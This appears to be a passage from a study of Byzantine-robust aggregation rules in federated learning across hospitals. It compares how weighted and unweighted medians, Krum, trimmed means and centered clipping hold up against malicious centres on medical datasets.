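Weighting by sample size raises accuracy for every rule in the table when all centres are honest, but it also changes the breakdown point of the median. The weighted median sorts the values in each coordinate and picks the one at which the cumulative weight reaches one half. Centre 0 has 53.4% of the weight, so its value is always picked. The unweighted median of six centres should withstand two Byzantine centres, but the weighted median fails if centre 0 alone is Byzantine. In that case, accuracy dropped to around 12%, close to random guessing.

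Conversely, the other five centres together have only 46.6% of the weight, so the weighted median would tolerate all five being Byzantine. Robustness now depends on the share of the data that faulty workers hold rather than on how many there are. Centered clipping and the geometric median have the same problem when they use weights. The trimmed mean and MultiKrum avoided it because, in Malkani's versions, the values to keep are selected by counting workers before the weights are applied.

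Centre 0's control over the median is a problem even if centre 0 is honest. Under the weighted median, accuracy on centre 1's own patients was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under the weighted mean. Centres 1 to 5 each lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on their own patients by leaving the collaboration.

The control runs are also needed to interpret the unweighted results. When centre 0 attacked, the unweighted median lost 11.3 points compared with the run in which all centres were honest. But 7.5 of those points came from losing centre 0's data, which no aggregation rule can restore. That leaves 3.8 points attributable to the attack itself, so the median mostly worked.

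Robust rules could also reduce accuracy when there was no attack. On the breast cancer data, Krum ranked 69.0% of comparable patient pairs in the right order of survival, compared with 82.0% for plain averaging. It chose the update from the smallest region, which had 40 patients, 4.4 times as often as uniform random selection would. Some error is unavoidable in the worst case, since the bound for guessed f gives κ ≥ 0.2 for six honest workers and a server that expects one fault. Centered clipping stayed within 0.2 points of the unweighted mean on the breast cancer and skin-lesion data.

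On the heart data, the unweighted robust rules were about as accurate under attack as the unweighted mean. Averaged over attackers and attacks, they reached 64.1% to 65.0% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for the mean. With four hospitals and one attacker, the trimmed mean is the same as the median, and Malkani excluded Krum because its original definition needs at least five workers, although the later definition would have allowed it.

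In these small networks, an attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. With four or six workers and one attacker, the standard formula for the A Little Is Enough attack gives a shift of zero standard deviations, so the attacker sends the exact mean. Malkani therefore added a version with a shift of one standard deviation. Under this version, the worst-served honest hospital's score on the heart data barely changed with plain averaging but fell by 9.5 points with the median.

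The study is limited to linear models, and its breast cancer test set contains only 32 deaths, so the regional results for that dataset are noisy. It also assumes that hospitals truthfully report the size of their training sets. If they do not, even the smallest skin-lesion centre, with 351 training images, could control the weighted median by claiming to have 18,300.
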